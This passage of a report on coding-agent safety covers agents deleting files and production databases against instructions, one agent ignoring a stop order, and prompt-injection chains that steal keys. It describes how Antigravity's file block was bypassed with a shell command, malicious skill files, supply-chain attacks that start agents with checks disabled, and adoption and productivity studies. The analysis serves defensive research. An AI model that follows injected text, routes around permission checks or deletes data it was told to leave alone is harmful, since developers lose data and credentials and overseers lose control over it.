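Many commenters blamed the people who lost the files. According to TechRadar, an automatic summary of more than 1,400 Reddit responses to the September case called it a "major skill issue". In a Hacker News discussion of the December case, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter pointed out that the flag for bypass mode has "dangerously" in its name.

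They are right about backups. Developers knew long before coding agents existed that drives fail and people delete the wrong folder. The September user had no usable second copy of a project with tens of thousands of files, and Guillemot had no daily backup of a machine on which he gave agents a lot of freedom. A backup is cheap, and only the user can arrange one for a laptop.

A missing backup makes an accident worse but doesn't cause it. The September user had told the agent to leave the live files alone. Crane's agent was working in staging, and he hadn't asked it to delete a volume. Someone who leaves a contractor alone with the only copy of a manuscript is careless, but the contractor is still responsible for shredding it. An agent can't bear that responsibility, so it falls on the company that built the agent and the person who gave it access.

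Bypass mode doesn't account for all the accidents either, since Wolak reportedly wasn't using it. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 public reports, the model's own mistakes in 168, and weaknesses in the surrounding software in 218. These categories overlap, so they can't be used to divide up the blame, and some reporters may have left out that they had turned the prompts off. Still, recklessness by users probably doesn't explain all of these accidents. Experience doesn't seem to be a reliable protection, since even an AI safety researcher at Meta lost hundreds of emails to an OpenClaw agent that ignored her instruction to stop.

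The PocketOS case shows most clearly that user error and product fault can both contribute to an accident. Crane stored a powerful token on a machine where an agent could find it. Railway made that kind of token the easiest to create and let it delete a production disk with no way to undo the deletion. Some commenters thought Crane's demand for a confirmation step was odd, because programs use an API and nobody is there to type "DELETE". That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a 48-hour delay, which doesn't require anyone to be present and which Railway already used in its dashboard.

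There is also a practical reason to look beyond user error. Railway's delay protects every customer, including those who never read about PocketOS, while advice to be careful protects only the people who follow it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents reported less careful review.

### From individual cases to rates

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and a log can show how. The December command leaves little doubt that an agent can add the home folder to a list of things to delete. To estimate how likely that is, developers would also need to know how many times agents have deleted test folders without incident, which people rarely post about.

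*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports, 205 of them from GitHub issues, where people go when something has broken. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, accidental or otherwise. The rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws with no known damage. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the losses were at least partly unrecoverable. That figure is probably too high for accidents in general, and collecting more reports wouldn't fix that, because someone who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to write about it. Damage that nobody notices also goes unreported.

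*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started from 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 of them (3.3 percent) as safety problems. That percentage is a share of the issues collected and doesn't measure how often sessions go wrong.

Some incident reports are mistaken. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to compare 253 reports with the most detailed sources the agents could open. The agents confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. A headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. In another case, a developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding his uncommitted work, then found that a tool he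 had written was doing it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the causes named in reports were believable. In one example, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of the company SaaStr, despite instructions not to change anything. According to the report, the cause was a database that development work shared with the live site. The researchers built an offline version in which the project's tests used the production database, and a second version in which the tests used a temporary one. Current models asked to fix a bug wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with the first version, and in none of the 15 with the second.

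Across all the researchers' reconstructions, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs. With the hazard removed, they made it in at most 1 percent. This comparison is much stronger evidence about causes than a victim's account, because the two versions differed only in the suspected cause. The results also suggest that the accidents aren't limited to older models.

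Those percentages don't measure the risk on an ordinary working day, because every session in the first version contained a trap and nobody knows how many developers' machines contain one. A reconstruction also can't recover the original company's logs, so it can show that a cause was sufficient but can't prove that it was the actual cause.

The experiments suggest a fix. After each tool output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, it stayed between 83 and 98 percent. But somebody has to know about the hazard beforehand to write such a warning, and Crane and the September user apparently didn't.

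This evidence doesn't show whether agents make more mistakes than people, because none of the studies gave both the same hazardous tasks and counted the losses. Developers have also deleted their own home folders by typing `rm -rf ~` to remove a stray folder, the same mistake as in issue 12637. Even if agents made fewer mistakes per command, a developer who runs several of them all day could still have more accidents, because the agents would issue far more commands.

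## Attacks that reach the machine through the agent

An attacker who gains influence over the agent can deliberately cause the same kinds of damage as the accidents above, or steal data.

### Why a model follows instructions it finds

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website is open to SQL injection if it builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type. A visitor who is asked for a name can type part of a command instead, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

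Language models receive a single stream of text and have no equivalent way to separate its parts. The harness can label which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and vendors train models to give tool output less authority. But models learn to do this from examples, and nothing guarantees that they always will.

Some defences train the model to ignore instructions in data, and others scan the data for them, but both work less well on software projects because these also contain legitimate instructions. A more promising approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions. Jha and colleagues note, however, that researchers have tested it mainly on general assistants, and that a coding agent usually has to read the project's files to plan.

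Many public projects let strangers file issues (bug reports or requests), and developers often ask agents to fix them. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers at Concordia University turned six issues from two real projects into 696 malicious variants. It reports that attacks targeting `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that many agents read, succeeded 79 percent of the time. An attacker who can change that file may influence later sessions too.

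An attacker can also split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces across several files. Jha and colleagues cite a benchmark, LITMUS, in which models that resisted single harmful messages often followed instructions staged this way. Some attacks contain no instruction, such as a subtly insecure login example planted in documentation. If an agent copies it, the result looks like an ordinary bug.

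### From a web page to a stolen key

Suppose a developer asks an agent to connect a project to a payment service, and the agent finds a setup guide on the web that an attacker wrote. Most of the guide is accurate, but it also contains instructions, in text too small for a person to notice, for AI tools to collect the project's settings and send them to an outside address.

The attack has to get through several steps, and broad permissions matter more at some than at others:

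| Step | What might stop it | What broad permissions change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the guide | A permission prompt about the site | Little, since the developer wants the guide |
| The model acts on the hidden text | Its training, or a warning from auto mode's scanner | Nothing about the model itself |
| The agent reads the service key in `.env` | A deny rule, or a sandbox that hides the file | An allow rule for Python lets a script get around a deny rule |
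| The agent sends the key out | A permission prompt, auto mode's classifier or a network limit | Bypass mode removes the prompt and the classifier; a Python rule removes the prompt in Manual mode |
| The attacker uses the key | Narrow rights or a short lifetime | Nothing |

In Manual mode, Claude Code can read project files without asking, so the permission prompt before the key leaves the machine may be the developer's only chance to intervene. A developer who approves prompts by reflex would miss it. In bypass mode without a network limit, the developer never gets that chance, and the theft depends entirely on whether the model follows the instructions in the text.

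Some Codex users, like some Claude Code users, have Python rules. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. They also found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its checks turned off. These users work at a company that builds agents, so unfamiliarity with the technology is an unlikely explanation.

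The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a similar theft in November 2025 against Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the poisoned page was also a setup guide with hidden text. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to the project's `.env` file, so the agent read it with a shell command. The browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a public service that records whatever anyone sends to it, so the agent could send the file's contents there. Google listed the weakness among the known issues it was working on.

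### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. A coding agent on a laptop typically meets all three conditions with ordinary settings. It can read the developer's keys, it reads packages and web pages that strangers wrote, and it can use the network. He argues that the danger comes from the combination, so removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Removing one is a more practical goal than making a model that no text can fool.

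The untrusted content is the hardest to remove. A developer could restrict the agent to files that colleagues wrote, but most projects depend on outside packages, and an agent that can't read their documentation or error messages is much less useful.

Removing private data is more realistic. An agent has little worth stealing if it runs in a container with no personal files and its only key is to a test account. Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. But the source code may be confidential, and the agent can't work without it.

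Willison considers the outgoing connection the easiest to restrict. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison liked that fixed rules enforce these limits, because a model enforcing them could itself be fooled. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect reliably against a determined attacker.

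An agent that can connect only to approved addresses can still leak files if outsiders can store data at one of them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to only a few domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor found that an attacker with an Anthropic account could get the agent to upload a victim's files there, then collect them. Any coding agent that needs GitHub has the same problem, because an attacker can have a GitHub account too. Limiting the agent to the project's own repository is safer than approving the whole site.

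Willison's conditions describe theft, but an attacker who only wants to destroy files needs only to reach an agent that can delete them, without private data or an outgoing connection. An instruction hidden in a package the developer installed earlier could make the agent delete the home folder on a laptop with no network access. Developers need backups and limits on the agent's file access to guard against this.

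### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic paid the firm Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection, using the public versions from 17 July 2026. Anthropic published the results in its August announcement about auto mode. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

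| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but the bypass row makes that evidence weaker. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09 percent is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could hardly improve on that, so almost all the protection came from the models themselves. The reviewer made a much bigger difference in Codex, where successes fell from about 137 in 720 attempts to 42.

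The 7 percent miss rate from outside testing of auto mode's classifier shows what may happen when the model doesn't resist an attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the classifier had to judge harmful actions directly. Anthropic stresses that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the figure isn't a miss rate for everyday work. But it does suggest that the zero in the table depends on both the model's resistance and the classifier.

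The comparison between the companies is less reliable than it appears. Anthropic commissioned the test, and its article appears to be the only published account of it. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. Those attacks might work better on other Claude models than on other companies' models, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. On the other hand, Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

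OpenAI's models did worse in the scenarios that used a web browser. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, without the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions, so the results may differ from what customers would see. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review in the week before Anthropic published, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the figures.

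The zero also has statistical limits. Ten runs of one scenario are close to repeats, so the most cautious reading is that each model faced 72 separate trials. Zero failures in 72 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent on new scenarios of the same kind. A real attacker could also keep adjusting an attack against the current model until it worked, which Trajectory Labs didn't do for any model in the table.

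#### OpenAI's own figures

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that 3.77 percent of indirect attacks succeeded in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks are hidden in material that reaches the model through a tool. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time.

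NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, quotes results from Sol's June safety report. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, but 0.910 against attacks through function calls, the general way a model uses tools. Coding agents depend on function calls, so the lower score is more relevant to them. According to OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the connector test used known attacks and the function-calling test used stronger ones. The update reports the same connector score for a newer version of Sol in ChatGPT, but Codex was still using the earlier version.

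Depending on the test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed almost never, about 4 percent of the time, or nearly a fifth of the time. The results differ because the tests use different attacks and surrounding safeguards, so a single percentage for a model means little without a description of both.

Auto-review's score in another test is harder to reconcile with the Trajectory Labs result. Trębacz and colleagues found in April that it refused 99.3 percent of artificial cases in which an injected instruction led to running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they included deletions and data tampering, it refused 90.2 percent, though they considered most of the misses too minor to block. In the Trajectory Labs test, switching from Full Access to Auto-review stopped only about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

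One possible reason is that Auto-review doesn't check every action. By default, Codex works in a sandbox without network access, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer refused 7 of the other 720. This design keeps interruptions rare, but the reviewer can't stop harm within the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee, and their testers found ways to mislead it.

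Attackers are also getting better tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections, succeeded in 84 percent of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 percent for human testers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red also got a Codex agent running the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to leak sensitive data. OpenAI uses these attacks to train its newer models, which is presumably part of why they resist better. But others could build a similar system, so tests that rely on attacks written by people may understate the danger.

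#### Why a small percentage can still be too high

Willison argues that blocking 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. An attacker can also reach many people at once. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned page and the rates from the Trajectory Labs test applied, the attack would succeed against about 1,900 of them if they ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access, 580 if they ran it in Auto-review, and 9 if they ran Claude in bypass mode. Nine is far fewer than 1,900, but each successful attack could still expose a company's cloud key.

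Willison asked for independent confirmation because he worried that a malicious package could come with instructions to run a setup program before the tests, and that this program could steal data. Many legitimate packages have a similar step, so he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would detect the dangerous one.

Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time (Willison 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison later accepted a reader's objection that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed hidden instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, but the distinction wouldn't help a developer. Rehberger and Willison both advise running unattended agents in a sandbox, container or virtual machine with restricted network access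 and no personal keys.

### Malicious skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular kind of job. Developers download skills from public registries or copy them between projects. A malicious skill doesn't depend on the agent mistaking data for instructions, as an ordinary prompt injection does, because skills are meant to be instructions.

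In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such files. They took 471 commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks, and had six language models each write an innocent-sounding description of every command. The resulting 2,826 skills each presented a command as a required step before any other work. The researchers then asked two agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in a project containing one of the skills. Both agents could run any command without approval.

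Gemini CLI followed the malicious step in about 96 percent of runs and Qwen Code in about 72 to 74 percent. Across all 5,629 completed runs, the agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99 percent. When the attack failed, it was mostly by luck, because the agent never mentioned the step or mentioned it and moved on. In 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the step because it had nothing to do with building a web app. Skipping irrelevant steps is useful because an agent can do it without working out that they are malicious.

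Qwen Code resisted some kinds of attack more than others. It complied with 38.5 percent of commands for sending data out but 84.7 percent of commands for avoiding detection, which can look like routine administration. Gemini CLI complied with about 96 percent of both.

In these figures, Yang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent announced that it would run the command, and they could confirm only one case in which it did. They attribute this to their two-minute time limit and restricted test environment, which could have stopped an agent before it acted. That's plausible, but we can't tell from the study how many of the agents would otherwise have run the command.

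The rate for Qwen Code is also uncertain because its replies were ambiguous. Three language models judged the transcripts by majority vote, and their individual estimates of the success rate were 22, 72 and 95 percent. One of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing the votes, which gave an estimate of 71 percent. The overall figure is therefore probably reasonable.

The request may have encouraged the agents to comply, because it included instructions to review the available skills and "execute necessary steps non-interactively", and the malicious command was labelled as necessary. Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because real attackers could use subtler disguises. But because they used one task, one disguise and this request, the rates could also be higher than a typical developer would see. The study didn't include Claude Code or Codex.

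Malicious skills exist outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that checked 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. The chance of installing one depends on how often people download it, which attackers can increase by imitating a popular skill's name. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a downloaded skill like an unknown program and checking it before an agent can load it.

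### Attacks on real developers

Several attacks have already reached developers through software they trusted. In these supply-chain attacks, the attacker tampers with something the victim's software depends on. Coding agents played a different part in each case below.

In July 2025 someone used an overly powerful access token to alter Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor, adding instructions for the coding agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then released the altered version, 1.84.0, to its users. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error prevented the added code from running, and the company replaced the release. Amazon's release process hadn't stopped the change, so only that error protected users. Cutting off the agent's outgoing connection wouldn't have saved local files, because the attack was meant to destroy data rather than steal it.

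The attack on Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects, succeeded. On 26 August 2025 attackers used a stolen token to publish altered versions of Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to the project's security notice, installing one of them ran a script that searched the machine for credentials and posted them to a repository under the victim's own GitHub account. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks turned off and asked it to help find files worth stealing.

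The malicious script was already running under the developer's account, so the attackers didn't need to trick an agent into reading a poisoned page. The agent gave them a flexible search tool that was already installed and logged in. The developer's own permission habits offered little protection, since the script supplied the option that skips the prompts. The destination, GitHub, also shows the weakness of approving whole sites, because many development machines need access to it.

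In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to release an altered version of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attacker apparently got in through an AI agent that Cline used to sort issues filed on its GitHub page. About a week earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published findings showing that text in an issue could hijack that agent and open a path to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. According to Khan, another person had found his test and used it against the project.

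The altered version installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on the machines of people who updated. According to Cline's notice, this version was available for about eight hours and nothing else in the package had changed. OpenClaw isn't itself malware, so the damage was probably small, but the attacker could have installed something much worse. No setting in the affected users' own agents would have prevented this, because the hijacked agent ran on Cline's build system and the users only installed an update.

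A container would have helped with Nx and Cline if the developer had installed the packages inside it. The Nx script would have found the project's secrets and any key the developer had passed in, but not the SSH keys and saved logins elsewhere on the laptop. Developers who put only the agent in a container and still install packages directly on the laptop don't get that protection.

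## How agent tools spread through workplaces, and what adopters gain

Coding agents have spread quickly despite these accidents and attacks. In the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31 percent of respondents used AI agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that by late April 2026 the share was 59 percent in a smaller survey of 1,100 people. Most of the growth came from daily users, whose share rose from 14 to 37 percent.

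Using an agent doesn't require giving it broad permissions. In the April survey, 63 percent of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 percent blocked agents from making system changes without approval. But these are self-reports, and someone whose settings let an agent run any Python code without approval might well give the same answers.

### How many developers use agents

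The two Stack Overflow figures are hard to compare because the surveys probably reached different kinds of people. The share of respondents who used no AI tools also rose, from 14 to 21 percent, and it's unlikely that many developers gave up AI in a year when agent use nearly doubled.

Other surveys from 2026 give quite different numbers. JetBrains (2026), which makes code editors, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90 percent used coding agents at work at least weekly. Stack Overflow ran its next annual survey from late June to early August. Of the 17,464 people who answered its question about AI use, 65.9 percent chose "assistants or agents", according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). That category includes tools with much less access to the machine.

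Weekly use allows a fairer comparison. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 50 percent of respondents used agents at least weekly. In JetBrains' survey a month or two later, 90 percent did. Growth can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and neither can the mix of jobs, because 51 percent of full-stack developers in the April survey used agents weekly. The remaining explanations are who chose to answer and what they counted as an agent.

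Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people volunteer for Stack Overflow's annual survey, mostly after seeing it on the company's site, blog or mailing list. Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI in 2026 and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so its 2026 figures aren't fully comparable with those from earlier years. JetBrains describes its survey as globally representative, but the company sells AI coding tools. A large share of developers clearly now use agents as ordinary tools, though nobody knows the share to within 20 percentage points.

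### Who tried a new agent at Microsoft

Surveys like these don't show how people came to start using an agent, but Microsoft has better data because it can see which engineers used its agents and which could have but didn't. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) analyses records covering tens of thousands of the company's engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026.

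Their adoption analysis covers Copilot CLI, a terminal-based coding agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. They started with everyone who had a software engineering job title, then excluded two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, anyone else who held or had held a Claude Code licence, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. The remaining engineers faced the same choice. They had been able to use Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study is about trying a new kind of tool rather than AI in general.

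The researchers modelled each engineer week by week. The outcome was whether the engineer opened Copilot CLI for the first time that week, and engineers dropped out of the data once they had done so. In simplified form, the model is:

```
log(p / (1 - p)) = week + division + engineer's background + colleagues' recent use
```

Here `p` is the probability that an engineer who hasn't yet tried the tool tries it this week. The week term accounts for events that affected the whole company, such as holidays, and the division term accounts for lasting differences between divisions. Background covers career stage, years at Microsoft, previous weekly pull requests, and earlier use of Copilot in an editor.

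Colleagues' recent use means use in the previous 14 days by any of three groups: people who had exchanged at least three code reviews with the engineer, people who report to the same manager's manager, and the engineer's direct manager. For each group, the table compares recent use with no use.

| Who was using Copilot CLI | Odds of trying it | Weekly chance of trying it, if 2% otherwise | Odds of continuing |
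|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of review partners | +54% | 3.0% | Rose similarly |
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager | +216% | 6.1% | +66% |
| The direct manager | +82% | 3.6% | +22% |

#### Odds and probabilities

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 216 percent increase in the odds isn't a 216 percent increase in the probability. Murphy-Hill et al. don't give the rate for engineers without such colleagues, so the 2 percent in the table is an assumption. It corresponds to odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. A 216 percent increase multiplies these odds by 3.16, which gives 0.0645. The probability is then 0.0645 / 1.0645, or 6.1 percent.

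When the probability is this low, it grows almost as fast as the odds. At higher probabilities it grows much more slowly. The same proportional increase in the odds would raise a probability of 40 percent to 68 percent.

If the weekly chances stayed at 2 and 6.1 percent for 16 weeks, about 28 percent of the first group and 63 percent of the second would have tried the tool. The model multiplies the effects, so an engineer with all three kinds of colleague would have nearly nine times the odds of an engineer with none, and a weekly chance of about 15 percent.

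Other traits were more weakly linked to first use. The odds of first use were 83 percent higher for engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on at least 60 days in the previous three months, and 34 percent higher for those who had opened two or more pull requests a week. Career stage and years at the company made little difference.

#### Trying it and continuing

Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted an engineer as continuing to use Copilot CLI if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. For continued use, the links with the manager and the wider group of colleagues were much weaker. The link with review partners weakened less, perhaps because people who review each other's code do similar work, so a tool that suits one tends to suit the other.

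Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the new tool, but their odds of continuing were 12 to 15 percent lower, possibly because they could return to a familiar tool. In LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), Daniel Russo, who studies software engineering at Aalborg University, says that people try tools for social reasons but keep using them based on fit.

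### Did colleagues cause the adoption?

The engineers' coworkers used the tool first, so the engineers' own first use can't have caused their coworkers' use. But the coworkers may not have influenced the engineers either. People under the same senior manager often work on related products, and if Copilot CLI suits that work, many of them may find it useful independently. Teams also hire people with similar tastes. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate influence from this tendency of similar people to cluster.

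An instruction from management could also make engineers appear to follow their colleagues. If a senior manager told a group of 60 engineers in February to try the tool, some would start sooner than others over the next month. The early ones would then count as colleagues who were already using it, and the later ones would appear to follow them. The model's controls wouldn't account for an instruction to one group in one month, because the week term covers only company-wide changes and the division term covers only differences that lasted throughout the study.

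This might be why the link was strongest for colleagues under the same manager's manager. Those colleagues share a boss who can tell them all to do something, while review partners may not. LeadDev's interpretation is that engineers take adoption across the wider group as a sign of what the organisation values, and the data fit both explanations.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure which engineers had been told to use the tool, so their results can't support LeadDev's headline claim that peer pressure mattered more than mandates. A better test would give randomly chosen teams early access, which Microsoft's rollout didn't do, and check whether neighbouring teams then adopted the tool sooner.

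The researchers recommend that companies make engineers' use of these tools visible to colleagues. This advice assumes that seeing colleagues use the tools leads engineers to adopt them. It also suits the researchers' employer, which sells Copilot. They disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure.

#### Learning or fear

Even if coworkers did influence each other, they may have been learning from each other rather than acting out of FOMO. An engineer who watches a coworker finish a tedious job in ten minutes learns something useful about the tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers learned about new tools very effectively from their peers.

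Cat Hicks, a psychologist who has written a book about software teams, describes both motives in LeadDev's article. One engineer sees everyone adopting a tool and feels excited because the workplace seems a safe place to learn, while another worries about looking foolish and getting into trouble with the boss. Hicks says both workplaces produce the same adoption figures in the short term.

Microsoft's figures for continued use don't separate the motives either. Someone who tried the tool only to avoid looking behind might drop it within a week or keep using it for as long as their manager is watching. The researchers also collected 609 written survey responses, and the ones they quote mostly describe useful work. But those respondents had all attended an internal event about agents, and people who dread the tools may have stayed away.

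### Targets, leaderboards and reviews

Some employers don't leave adoption to example. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite several cases and study one of them closely:

- In April 2025 the e-commerce company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in the same memo that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use, and that teams asking for more people had to show why AI couldn't do the job.
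- In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company, which He and colleagues don't name, told engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month.
- In August 2025 *Fortune* reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt the tools.

A Meta employee built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. According to an April 2026 *Fortune* report that Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote, Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would cost about $1.4 million at the list price of Claude Opus 4.6. Because an employee built the dashboard, it looks more like a contest among colleagues than an official target, but a ranking can still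 put pressure on people.

Russo warns that once usage becomes a metric, adoption may become a way to manage impressions. Token counts are especially easy to inflate, because an agent that repeats failed attempts all night uses more tokens than one that fixes the problem in five minutes. Ranking people by tokens also gives them a reason to remove permission prompts, since an agent uses no tokens while it waits for approval. This last point is an inference from how tokens are counted, and none of these cases includes an engineer who widened an agent's permissions to climb a leaderboard or meet a target.

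Employers can drive adoption more directly than LeadDev's headline suggests. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found that most developers who took up Claude Code did so in a wave that the June 2025 email set off. Pressure can also come from the industry. Marc Backes, a senior engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), says that his does, and that his manager isn't pushing him.

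### What non-adopters miss

Whether people are right to worry about missing out depends partly on how much adopters gain. Randomised trials give the cleanest comparison, but the best-known ones tested older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers. It found that an AI assistant that only suggested code as people typed raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with a plausible range of about 6 to 46 percent.

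METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. It had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR's later data do not support the claim that AI slows developers down, though people still cite this result as evidence for it. In February 2026, METR reported on a second round that began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect.

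METR considered the new estimates unreliable because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger than the estimates.

#### More pull requests at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also measured output at Microsoft. They looked at engineers who used Copilot CLI or Claude Code in the week of 5 January and estimated how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the agents, based on the engineers' earlier records and on coworkers who never used either tool. The adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with a plausible range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

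The researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, which supports the original result. The gain also lasted, at 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The average holdout might not merge 24 percent more, because people who start using a tool in its first week are probably the keenest, and the analysis covered only engineers who were already merging code regularly. A second analysis compared each engineer's output across different weeks. Engineers merged 50 percent more in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 15 percent more in weeks with three days of use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't claim that the extra use caused the extra output, because engineers may use agents more in weeks when the work suits them.

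#### The company that set out to double its output

The company that He and colleagues studied is close to a best case, because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to coworkers in the same month. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. In their main estimate, AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14 and 18 percent, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these stricter methods understate a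 gain that grows over time.

The early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used the tools. A developer who sees an agent user merging twice as many pull requests could therefore easily overestimate what they would gain from the tools, because that user may have merged twice as many before adopting them.

It is also unclear how much a late starter loses. If the gain comes from practice, someone who waits nine months is nine months behind, but if it comes from better models, they get much of it on the first day. Developers at this company gained practice in the same months that the models improved, so He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

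Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target based on pull requests encourages that. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in output. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance.

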